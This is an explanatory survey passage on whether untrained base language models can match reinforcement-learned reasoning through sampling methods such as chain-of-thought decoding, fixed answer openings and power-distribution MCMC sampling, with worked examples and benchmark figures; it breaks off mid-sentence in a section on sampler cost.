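# Matching reinforcement-learned reasoning with untrained base models: sampling and steering

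## Base models, reasoning training and two explanations of its gains

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or get answers right. For mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps, developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes successful solutions more probable. This produces a reasoning model, which writes out a long solution before giving an answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports that this kind of training raised a base model's accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

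Several research groups have since asked how much of that gain required the training. They leave the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and alter either how a program picks words from the model's predictions or the model's internal activity while it writes. Some of these methods recover most of the gain on some tests. The meaning of these results depends on what a base model's probabilities already contain and how the reward changes them.

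### Tokens, traces and temperature

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the program running it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The full text that a model writes in answer to a problem, reasoning included, is a trace. The probability of a trace, its sequence likelihood, is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

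p(trace) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A trace's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the trace gets longer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, averaged 600 tokens on competition problems. If each of 600 tokens had probability 0.9, the whole trace would have a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. Any particular solution is therefore unlikely, even from a model that nearly always gets the problem right. Accuracy depends on the combined probability of all the traces that end in the correct answer, of which there may be a great many.

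Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it always produces the same trace. That trace need not be the most probable one overall, because the most probable token at one step may lead only to improbable continuations. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding the most probable trace is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs can give different traces.

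Temperature controls how random sampling is. The program raises each token's probability to the power α = 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 0.25 raises the leading token to 0.94. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Low-temperature sampling adjusts probabilities one token at a time, which differs from raising the likelihood of whole traces to a power and sampling from the resulting "power distribution".

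### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning for reasoning (reasoning RL) trains a model in a loop. The model samples several traces for one problem. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives the trace a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make rewarded traces more probable and the others less probable, and the updated model samples the next traces.

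The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each trace by subtracting its group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 16 traces per problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct trace scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every trace's reward equals the average, and the problem gives no signal about correctness. DeepSeek also rewarded traces for following a set format, but did not reward the quality of the reasoning.

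Reasoning RL can only reinforce solutions that the model has managed to write, which gives some reason to suspect that it mostly draws on abilities the base model already has. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the model changes during training. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, and after the first few, the model writing the traces was no longer the base model. A kind of solution that was too rare to be sampled at the start could become common enough to be sampled and rewarded.

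Many versions of the method add a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the base model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises the average reward minus the penalty. Across all possible distributions over traces, exactly one does this best:

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

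Here y is a trace, π_base(y) is its probability under the base model, r(y) is its reward, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The ideal trained model is the base model with each trace's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as an update on evidence, with the base model as the prior.

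*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out the case where answers are either right or wrong. Its toy model has five possible outputs, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct, so the model is right half the time. At β = 0.5 the formula weights each correct output by e², about 7.4, which raises the share of correct outputs to 88%. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of the wrong outputs fall to zero and those of the correct ones approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The correct outputs keep the same proportions to one another throughout, so the limit is the base model conditioned on being right.

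The factor can also reverse a large initial disadvantage. If a wrong trace is 1,000 times as probable as a right one, the right trace overtakes it once 1/β exceeds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, that is, once β falls below roughly 0.145. Li and Liu (2026) analyse this condition in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* and note that it can make a model's behaviour change quite suddenly although the underlying process is smooth.

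Real training departs from the ideal that the formula describes. A network with a fixed number of weights may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then makes the model concentrate on a few correct outputs and lose the rest. Some developers drop the penalty altogether. DeepSeek kept it but replaced the reference model with the newest version every 400 steps, about two dozen times in all. In theory, the result is still the base model reweighted by reward, because each stage multiplies in another reward factor. In practice, each stage also adds approximation errors that the formula doesn't account for.

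Distillation can also produce a model that writes long solutions, without using rewards. Developers collect traces from a stronger reasoning model and train a weaker one to reproduce them token by token. DeepSeek did this with 800,000 samples made with R1 and no reinforcement learning afterwards. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 edition of the competition mentioned above, while a model of the same family and size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. Because the traces come from another model, they may contain methods that the student would never have produced. Still, knowing which algorithm was used is not enough to tell what a model gained. As Li and Liu point out, training a model to imitate its own filtered answers keeps it close to its existing behavior, while reinforcement learning that lets it search or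 use tools can move it further away.

### Reweighting, new learning and sharpening

There are two explanations of why reasoning RL improves a model, and both may be partly true. In the reweighting explanation, training increases the frequency of traces that would already appear in a practical number of samples from the base model. In the new-learning explanation, the model gains correct traces, or internal mechanisms for producing them, that the base model lacks or shows too rarely for practical sampling to find. Li and Liu make much the same distinction between "capability elicitation" and "capability creation".

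These definitions depend on the word "practical" because a language model gives some probability above zero to nearly every string of tokens. Strictly speaking, a base model can therefore produce almost any trace, and the KL formula could in principle make any trace more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget for sampling and search. They call this set its accessible support and concede that no single estimator measures it. The budget also affects how a training run is classified. If correct traces turn up once in 5,000 attempts, the same run counts as new learning with a budget of 100 samples and as reweighting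 with a budget of 50,000.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) raises the case of a base model that has each component skill but never combines them in one trace. Reinforcement learning that teaches the combination does not fit either explanation neatly.

Sharpening is a narrower claim than reweighting. It means reweighting towards traces that the base model already finds likely, with no outside signal of correctness. Huang and colleagues define it as tilting a model towards the responses it is most certain of, and the simplest measure of certainty is the logarithm of the sequence likelihood. If one puts that in place of the reward in the KL formula, the result is

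π_base(y) · exp(log π_base(y)/β) = π_base(y)^(1 + 1/β)

which is a power of the base model's own distribution. Sharpening is thus the special case of reweighting in which the model's confidence stands in for the checker. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) exploit this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, where they run both through the same training procedure and vary the reward and the penalty.

In Dymetman's toy example with five outputs, rewarding correct answers and sharpening the distribution have opposite effects. The two likeliest outputs, at 0.25 each, are both wrong. Rewarding correct answers raised the chance of a correct output from 50% to 88%, whereas squaring the probabilities and rescaling them lowers it to 42%, and raising them to the fourth power lowers it to 31%. Sharpening helps only where likelier traces tend to be correct, which has to be tested empirically. Huang and colleagues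 found that correct answers had noticeably higher likelihood than incorrect ones in one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on competition mathematics.

### Tests and measures

Five benchmarks recur in this research:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one about a seller of clips who finds 48 buyers in April and half as many in May, and puts the standard solutions at two to eight calculations.
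- MATH500 is a random subset of 500 competition problems, from geometry to number theory, drawn from the test half of the larger MATH dataset.
- HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python programming problems, each with unit tests that a correct program must pass.
- GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology; researchers mostly use its "Diamond" subset of 198.
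- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the contest on which DeepSeek tracked its training: 15 questions to a paper, each with a number as its answer.

The ordinary score on such a test is the chance that one trace is right. Pass@k is more generous: it is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled traces is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) print three HumanEval problems on which their Codex model succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Averaged over the three, pass@1 is 36%. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so with 100 attempts the first two problems are practically certain and the third has a 39% chance, and pass@100 is 80%. (When the success rates are themselves estimates, that expression is biased. Chen and colleagues instead draw n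 samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts combinations.)

Pass@k is a natural measure of what a base model can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@256 to approximate the limit of a model's capacity. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that one model got right only after training and found that its base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Pass@k can overstate ability in mathematics, where a trace can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests, where guessing often enough will hit the right option. Code with thorough tests is much harder to pass by luck.

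Pass@k also requires a checker that recognises the correct trace, which a user with one question usually doesn't have. Best-of-N instead draws N traces and keeps the one that scores highest, for instance by the model's own likelihood. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a version of Codex that they had further trained on correct functions, so it was not a base model. One sample solved 37.7% of HumanEval. With 100 samples, picking by unit tests solved 77.5% and picking by the highest average token log-probability solved 44.5%. Log-probability therefore gave only about a sixth of the gain that unit tests gave on the same samples. This is a fair first measure of the gap between sharpening and reweighting, at least for this rather crude form of sharpening.

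To compare a method with a trained model, researchers often report the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (method score − base score) / (reasoning-model score − base score)

Karan and Du report that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 49.6% on MATH500 under ordinary sampling, while the version trained with GRPO scores 78.5%. Lowering the base model's sampling temperature alone raises its score to 69.0%, which closes 19.4 points of the 28.9-point gap, or 67%.

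That figure is a reason for caution about base scores. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the same model, scores 49.8% on MATH500 in Karan and Du's table, while *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.9% with greedy decoding. Prompts and graders also differed, but Karan and Du's own low-temperature score for the model, 62.8%, suggests that decoding explains most of the difference. A method measured against the lower score can gain some points from a change in decoding alone. The "gap recovered" ratio is also misleading when training achieved little. GRPO raised the instruction-tuned model Phi-3.5-mini-instruct from 40.0% to 40.6% and low temperature raised it to 47.8%, which makes the ratio 1,300%.

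### Steering, and what a match can prove

Some methods steer a model by changing its activations as it writes, without changing its weights. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token and passes to the next layer. A steering vector v is a direction in the space of these activations, which has thousands of dimensions. Steering replaces the activations h with h + c·v, where c sets the strength. This can bring out a particular behaviour, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try another approach. Venhoff and colleagues use steering in a hybrid model, in which the base model writes the text and signals from a reasoning model determine when and how to steer it.

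Experiments with decoding, sampling and steering rely on the same inference. If a base model with unchanged weights can match a model trained with reasoning RL, the base model already had the ability in some sense, because no training added it. The strength of this inference depends on what information the method adds. A sampler that uses only the base model's own likelihoods adds computation but no knowledge of which answers are right. Steering vectors fitted to a reasoning model's traces add information from that model, so a match by steering shows that the base model can carry out a step once something else has chosen when to do it. With either method, failure is weaker evidence than success, since the method may have been too weak to elicit an ability the base model has. Two models with the same average score may also solve different problems.

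## Chain-of-thought decoding: reasoning found by changing the first token

Lowering the sampling temperature, which changes the odds at every token, took one base model two thirds of the way to its RL-trained version. Chain-of-thought decoding, an older method, intervenes only at the first token of the answer. Wang and Zhou introduced it at Google DeepMind in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024), about a year before DeepSeek published R1. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its answer. Researchers at the time obtained it by training on worked solutions or by asking for it in the prompt. Wang and Zhou objected to prompting because a good prompt may teach the model part of the solution, which makes it hard to tell what the model could have done alone.

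### The procedure, on a problem about apples

Chain-of-thought decoding prompts the base model with only "Q: [question] A:". Without this format, a base model tends to continue writing the question. The method then starts a branch from each of the k most probable first tokens of the answer, ten by default, instead of following only the most probable one. The model continues every branch greedily, so all differences between the branches result from the first token.

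The program now has to pick a branch without knowing the right answer. Wang and Zhou score each branch by how decisively the model wrote its final answer:

Δ = (1/n) · Σₜ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)]

The sum runs over the n tokens of the answer and excludes the reasoning tokens. p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable tokens at position t, given the preceding tokens in the branch. For the answer "60", Δ is the average of the margin at "6" and the margin at "0". Δ is close to 1 when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each position, and close to 0 when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

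In their running example, a child has 3 apples, the father has 2 more than the child, and the question is how many they have together. The father has 5, so the total is 8. On PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, the five likeliest first tokens are "5", "I", "We", "You" and "The", as Wang and Zhou show in their slides. The branches from "5", "We" and "The" go straight to the wrong answer, 5. Those from "I" and "You" work out the father's apples, add the two numbers and reach 8. For Mistral-7B, a smaller base model from the French company Mistral AI, Wang and Zhou print all ten branches:

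| Rank of first token | What the branch contains | Answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | the bare number | 5 | 0.227 |
| 2 | the question again | none | 0.722 |
| 3 | a one-line answer | 5 | 0.317 |
| 4 | both people's apples, then the total | 8 | 0.956 |
| 5 | the bare number after a new "A:" | 5 | 0.211 |
| 6 | a one-line answer | 5 | 0.313 |
| 7 | the word "Five" | 5 | not given |
| 8 | a one-line answer | 3 | not given |
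| 9 | both people's apples, then the total | 8 | 0.931 |
| 10 | the sum 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 | 0.902 |

A filter removes the second branch because it ends in a question mark. The simpler selection rule then returns 8, the answer of the branch with the highest Δ.

A second rule adds up Δ over all branches that give the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. This is meant to make the choice less sensitive to small differences between branches. On a GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, four branches reach the correct answer of 18 dollars, and their total of about 3.5 is far ahead of any other answer's. On the apples problem, the rule wrongly returns 5, because the branches that answer 5 total 1.97 and the two that answer 8 total 1.89. The error comes from the tenth branch, which calculates the father's apples correctly but stops there, with a Δ of 0.902. Δ seems to be high when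 a branch has written a calculation that determines the next number, whether or not the question needed that calculation. Over the whole GSM8K test, the two rules score almost the same: 25.1% and 25.3% for Mistral-7B, and 63.2% and 64.1% for PaLM-2 Large.

### Results on the models of the time

In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the method again on Mistral-7B and on two other small base models, Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their gains on Mistral are a little smaller than the original ones. MultiArith, the second test in the table, is a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps.

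| Base model | Source | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, chain-of-thought decoding | MultiArith, greedy | MultiArith, chain-of-thought decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Large | Wang and Zhou | 34.8% | 63.2% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | Wang and Zhou | 9.9% | 25.1% | 14.3% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Luo and colleagues | 10.5% | 21.9% | 16.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Luo and colleagues | 11.6% | 25.4% | 18.7% | 43.8% |
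| Llama-3.1-8B | Luo and colleagues | 17.9% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 72.3% |

Wang and Zhou tested PaLM-2 in four sizes, from X-Small to Large, and found gains of 10 to 30 percentage points on GSM8K at every size. They also tested year parity, which asks whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. Greedy decoding's accuracy on this task stayed flat as the models grew, while chain-of-thought decoding came close to 100% on the larger ones. The model can produce the birth year, but greedy decoding outputs "even" or "odd" first. Mistral-7B's accuracy on year parity rose from 35% to 66%, but for this model Wang and Zhou graded the answers against the birth years it gave when asked, because some of those years were wrong.

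Other decoding methods did not help Mistral-7B much. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 scored 7.5% on GSM8K, below greedy decoding, and a majority vote over ten sampled traces scored 12.9%. Given a plain question, the model puts most of its probability on tokens that begin a direct answer, so most random samples are direct answers.

The most useful evidence for the confidence measure Δ is a hand check of PaLM-2 Large on the first 100 GSM8K questions. The branch with the highest Δ contained step-by-step reasoning in 88% of them. Choosing that branch gave the right answer on 72 questions, compared with 44 for greedy decoding and 37 for choosing the branch with the highest sequence likelihood. Luo and colleagues looked at 100 GSM8K questions on which the top-ranked branch was wrong. Only 8 of the branches from the second-ranked token were correct, and their Δ averaged 0.73, compared with 0.09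 for the wrong ones. At the tenth-ranked token, 44 were correct, and the averages were 0.62 and 0.20. So Δ separates right from wrong answers on this kind of problem, though less sharply among the lower-ranked branches.

As the same figures show, correct reasoning often starts from a token that the model ranks low, so accuracy on base models generally kept rising as Wang and Zhou raised k. With instruction-tuned models, k mattered much less, apparently because training on step-by-step solutions had already moved most of the reasoning branches to the top of the list.

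Chain-of-thought decoding closed most of the gap between base and instruction-tuned models on GSM8K. The instruction-tuned PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8%, 33 points above the base model, and chain-of-thought decoding recovered 28.4 of those points, or 86%. For Mistral-7B, it recovered 71% of the gap. On MultiArith and year parity, the base Mistral-7B with chain-of-thought decoding beat the instruction-tuned version with greedy decoding. The method also raised the instruction-tuned Mistral's GSM8K score from 31.2% to 38.2%, because even that model sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards.

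These results are good for such a small change, but two things limit what one can conclude from them. First, Wang and Zhou never compared the method with reasoning RL, and an instruction-tuned model of 2024 is a much easier comparison than a reasoning model. They also allowed only 128 new tokens per answer on PaLM-2 and 200 on the Mistral base model for mathematics, which is enough for a school word problem but far too little for the long traces that reasoning models write. Second, a general instruction to reason in steps, with a single greedy trace, took PaLM-2 Large to 75.1%, well above its score with ten branches. The same instruction took Mistral-7B to only 17.5%. Combining it with chain-of-thought decoding and summed confidence reached 87.0% on PaLM-2 Large and 48.4% on Mistral-7B. Much of what the method recovers on a large model is therefore accuracy lost to the bare question format,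 under which the model hardly ever reasons.

### Why the first token

If the answer to the apples question begins with "5", the most likely next tokens are "apples" and a line break. Neither leads back to a calculation, so branching at the second token is too late. In the year parity question, a response that begins "Nicolas Cage was born in" has not yet given an answer, so a branch at the next token can still produce "1964" and then the right answer. It seems important to branch before the model has stated an answer, and for short questions only the first token is certain to be early enough.

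In their own version of the method, Luo and colleagues replaced the change at the first token with random sampling at every step. They still used ten traces and kept the rest of the procedure the same, but Gemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21.8% to between 7.9% and 9.4%. They also tried repairing a branch by going back to just before the first sharp drop in token probability and trying other tokens there. This raised the score on a reading-comprehension test from 52.7 to 54.6, while going back to a random or late point gave a slightly lower score than not going back at all.

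### Where it fails

The method can only find reasoning that starts from one of the k tokens, and Wang and Zhou concede that on harder tasks none of them may lead to a useful answer. They tested this on artificial puzzles whose length they could control, again with PaLM-2 Large. In one, a coin starts heads up and several people either flip it or don't. With two people, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, but with four it rose only from 48% to 55%. On the hardest of their arithmetic expressions, it rose from 0% to 16%. When they read the branches, they found correct reasoning on problems that took one or two steps and increasingly flawed reasoning from three steps on. Adding branches does not help if the model makes mistakes in all of them. It lost track of the coin, or worked through an expression from left to right, so that 6 + 8 × 3 + 5 came out as 47 instead of 35.

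Wang and Zhou attribute the pattern to pretraining data, arguing that correct chains of thought are harder to find for kinds of tasks that are rarer there. That is plausible, but they inferred rarity from how artificial the tasks look rather than measuring it. Length and unfamiliarity also rise together in their puzzles, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The confidence measure also has a weakness, which is that it depends on identifying the answer tokens. For Mistral-7B, Wang and Zhou took the last number in the trace or the last of the allowed options as the answer. For PaLM-2, they appended the words "So the answer is", let the model continue, and looked for the continuation in the original branch. Luo and colleagues instead scored the continuation. On GSM8K and MultiArith, much of the gain over greedy decoding often disappeared, and on a yes-or-no test about sports, accuracy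 fell by 5 to 12 points. This is probably because a model that has just written an answer is likely to repeat it, so every branch gets a high confidence score, including the wrong ones.

Free-form answers may have no fixed span to score, and two branches can give the same answer in different words. On a reading-comprehension test with Llama-3.1-8B, chain-of-thought decoding with the appended words included the reference answer in 40.9% of cases, compared with 60.6% for greedy decoding. *Dialogue Ontology Relation Extraction via Constrained Chain-of-Thought Decoding* (2024) adapts the method to questions with several answers at once, but it relies on the answers' fixed three-part format and leaves other formats to future work.

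### Variants, and a test on current base models

Luo and colleagues address these problems with GCoT-decoding. It chooses first tokens at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, following the Fibonacci numbers, so that ten branches reach rank 89 instead of rank 10. It scores the appended answer, with extra weight for longer reasoning, then groups answers that are close in meaning before adding up their confidence. On the reading-comprehension test just mentioned, it reached 67.2%. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, it beat the original method with Llama-3.1-8B, 41.7% to 36.3%, but lost to it with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The original method is still hard to improve on when the answer is a number at the end of the trace. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) builds a training method on the same branches and margin, with the model supplying its own feedback.

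*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) makes the comparison with reasoning RL that was missing in 2024. It chooses one answer opening for each model and uses it on every test problem, instead of searching over openings for each question. The study used two recent base models, Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. For each model, the researchers listed 20 probable two-token openings and had the model answer 30 training problems 16 times from each. They kept the opening whose sampled answers agreed most, without looking at the correct answers. For Olmo this was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay"; for Qwen it was "Alright" and a comma.

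With those two tokens in place, Olmo's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42% to 78%, while the version trained with reasoning RL scored 75%. Qwen went from 72% to 87%, about the same as its RL-trained version. The openings also helped on the three other mathematics tests. On HumanEval, only Olmo improved. Longer answers do not account for the gain. Olmo's traces grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but some other openings produced traces twice that length and scored below the unaided model.

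The study also found that the RL-trained and base models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens. After that, given the same preceding text, their predictions were close. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the opening token from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. When the base Olmo model continued an opening written by the RL-trained model, it matched that model's accuracy. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71% accuracy, while inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph gave 23% to 30%, which is worse than leaving it out.

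This is much stronger evidence than Wang and Zhou had, and it points towards reweighting, at least for these training runs. Both reasoning models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the Qwen model's reinforcement learning used only the MATH problems, so one could build stronger reasoning models from these bases.

Base models have also changed. Olmo's pretraining ends with a mid-training stage whose data include synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which open with "Okay". To test whether such data make an opening effective, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller mid-training mixture and trained the model again. Opening the answer with "Chicken" scored 2.4% on MATH500 after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data, about the same as "Okay" at 38.3%. "Okay" still worked without those examples, probably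 because it already worked before mid-training. A 2026 base model may therefore have learned part of its hidden reasoning from long solutions that its developers put into the pretraining data. If so, a match with reasoning RL shows only that this reasoning did not come from reinforcement learning.

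## Sampling from the power distribution

Fixing the first tokens of an answer sets how a trace starts, and the rest is sampled as usual. Karan and Du, at Harvard University, instead change the probability of the whole trace. Their method uses the probabilities a base model already assigns and needs no training, answer key or example solutions. They compared it with GRPO on the same three models. Karan presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

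### Raising whole traces to a power

The power distribution gives every trace x a probability in proportion to its sequence likelihood raised to a power α:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z, with Z = Σ p(x′)^α over all possible traces x′

At α = 1, the power distribution is the same as the base model's distribution. At α = 4, the value Karan and Du use for most tests, a trace twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely, and one ten times as likely becomes 10,000 times as likely. As α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the most likely trace. In the formula that links sharpening to reinforcement learning, α = 4 corresponds to a penalty β of 1/3.

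Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to the power α, and Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the two methods are the same. They differ in the order of two operations. The probability of a next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that continue through it. Low temperature adds these probabilities up and raises the total to the power α. The power distribution raises each trace's probability to the power α and then adds:

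low temperature: weight of a token ∝ (Σ p(x))^α

power distribution: weight of a token ∝ Σ p(x)^α

Both sums run over the traces that share the text so far and continue with that token.

Take a model that writes only two-token traces from the letters a and b. It never writes aa, it writes ab with probability 0.44, and it writes ba and bb with probability 0.28 each. The chance that a trace begins with a is then 0.44, and the chance that it begins with b is 0.56. With α = 2:

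| | Weight of a as first token | Weight of b as first token | Chance of starting with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56 | 44% |
| Low temperature | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.56² = 0.314 | 38% |
| Power distribution | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | 55% |

Low-temperature sampling starts a trace with *b* 62% of the time. It makes *ab*, the most likely trace, rarer than in the base model, because it picks the first token by comparing only the total probability of the traces that start with each token. The gap between it and the power distribution widens as α grows. At α = 4, a trace starts with token *a* 28% of the time under low-temperature sampling and 75% under the power distribution.

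Karan and Du give a general condition for this reversal. Suppose one token puts its whole probability ε on a single continuation, while a rival token spreads a larger probability ε′ evenly over N continuations. Low temperature always favours the rival, but the power distribution favours the first token whenever ε > ε′ / N^(1 − 1/α). With α = 4 and N = 1,000 the divisor is about 178, so the first token can be more than a hundred times less likely than the rival under the base model and still be favoured. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, prove that the two distributions can be almost disjoint even when traces have only two tokens. For example, in their construction, let the base model start with *b* ten times as often as with *a*, and let *a* have one continuation and *b* 10,000 equally likely ones. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling then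 picks *a* about 1% of the time, while sampling from the power distribution picks it about 99% of the time.

Karan and Du think this matters for reasoning because a few tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. A bad choice of method can have a high probability because many mediocre continuations follow it. The power distribution makes that choice less likely before the model writes anything further, which they describe as an implicit bias towards planning. The argument assumes that good solutions are the ones with a few very likely continuations. If ba and bb in the example were two wordings of the right answer and ab were a mistake, low-temperature sampling would be right 62% of the time and sampling from the power distribution only 45%.

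### The sampler, step by step

Sampling directly from the power distribution is infeasible because the normalizing constant Z is a sum over every possible trace. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and traces 600 tokens long, the sum has 10^1,800 terms. But p(x)^α is easy to compute for any one trace, since a single pass of the model gives the token probabilities, whose product is p(x). This gives the trace's probability under the power distribution up to the unknown factor 1/Z.

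Karan and Du therefore use Metropolis–Hastings, an algorithm that goes back to physics simulations of the 1950s and needs only ratios of probabilities. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which means that it keeps one current state, proposes a random change to it, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule. The rule makes the chain visit each state, in the long run, as often as the target distribution requires. Here the state is the text written so far, and the procedure is as follows:

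1. The program extends the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampling from the base model at temperature 1/α, which is 0.25.
2. It picks a position anywhere in the text so far, uniformly at random.
3. It keeps everything before that position and has the model write a new continuation from there to the end of the block, again at temperature 0.25.
4. It replaces the old text with the new one with probability A, given below, and otherwise keeps the old text.
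5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4 it returns to step 1 and adds the next block. It stops when the model ends its answer or the text reaches 3,072 tokens, which is 16 blocks.

The probability of accepting a proposed text x′ in place of the current text x is

A = min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The ratio of the p terms favours whichever text the base model finds likelier. The ratio of the q terms corrects for uneven proposals, because a text that comes up often as a proposal would otherwise end up over-represented. Z appears above and below the line and cancels.

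Because the proposals come from low-temperature sampling with the same α, most of the remaining terms cancel too. The low-temperature probability of a token is its base probability to the power α, divided by z, the sum of all the tokens' probabilities to the power α at that position. When one substitutes this into A, the powers drop out and only the z terms remain:

A = min{1, (product of z along the new continuation) / (product of z along the old one)}

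z is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one next token and small when it spreads the probability over several. At α = 4, two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 give z = 0.81, while three with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.14. The program therefore tends to keep a rewrite if the model's predictions were, overall, more concentrated along it than along the text it would replace.

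In the two-token example with α = 2, the model gives one token probability 1 after a, so z after a is 1. After b it has two equally likely options, so z is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the current trace is bb and the proposal is ab, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 and the program always accepts. For the reverse move, the ratio is 0.5 and the program accepts half the time. If every proposal restarts from the first token, the chance that the trace begins with a rises from 38% in the initial low-temperature draw to 50% after one step, 54% after two and 55% after three, which matches the target.

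Sampling a real trace is much harder. Any step may cut at the first token, so the chain can in principle reach every trace, and with enough steps it would sample from the power distribution exactly. But the number of steps required can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Karan and Du build the trace in blocks to avoid starting the chain from a very poor full-length draft, though ten steps per block is still few. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, conclude that with so few steps the sampler behaves more like a search for likelier text.

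The program makes dozens of proposals to produce a trace, but Karan and Du call the result single-shot because the program returns only one trace and uses no checker to choose it.

### Settings and cost

Karan and Du varied α and the number of steps per block. Accuracy on MATH500 peaked at α = 4 but changed little for any α of 2 or more. They note that at very large α the program would accept only rewrites that raise the likelihood, and that the likeliest text is not necessarily the best reasoned. Accuracy also rose with the number of steps up to ten, then levelled off. With no steps, the procedure is low-temperature sampling. Two steps added 3 to 4 percentage points, and going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4. They report their main result on MATH500 too, so their choice of settings may slightly inflate that result. The flat curve for α suggests that this effect is small.

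One can estimate the cost by counting tokens. While the program works on block k, the text is k × 192 tokens long. A random cut falls halfway along on average, so each proposal rewrites about k × 96 tokens. Karan and Du add this up over all the blocks and arrive at roughly N·T²/(4B) tokens for a trace of length T, with N steps per block and blocks of B tokens. An ordinary sample takes T tokens, so the multiplier is

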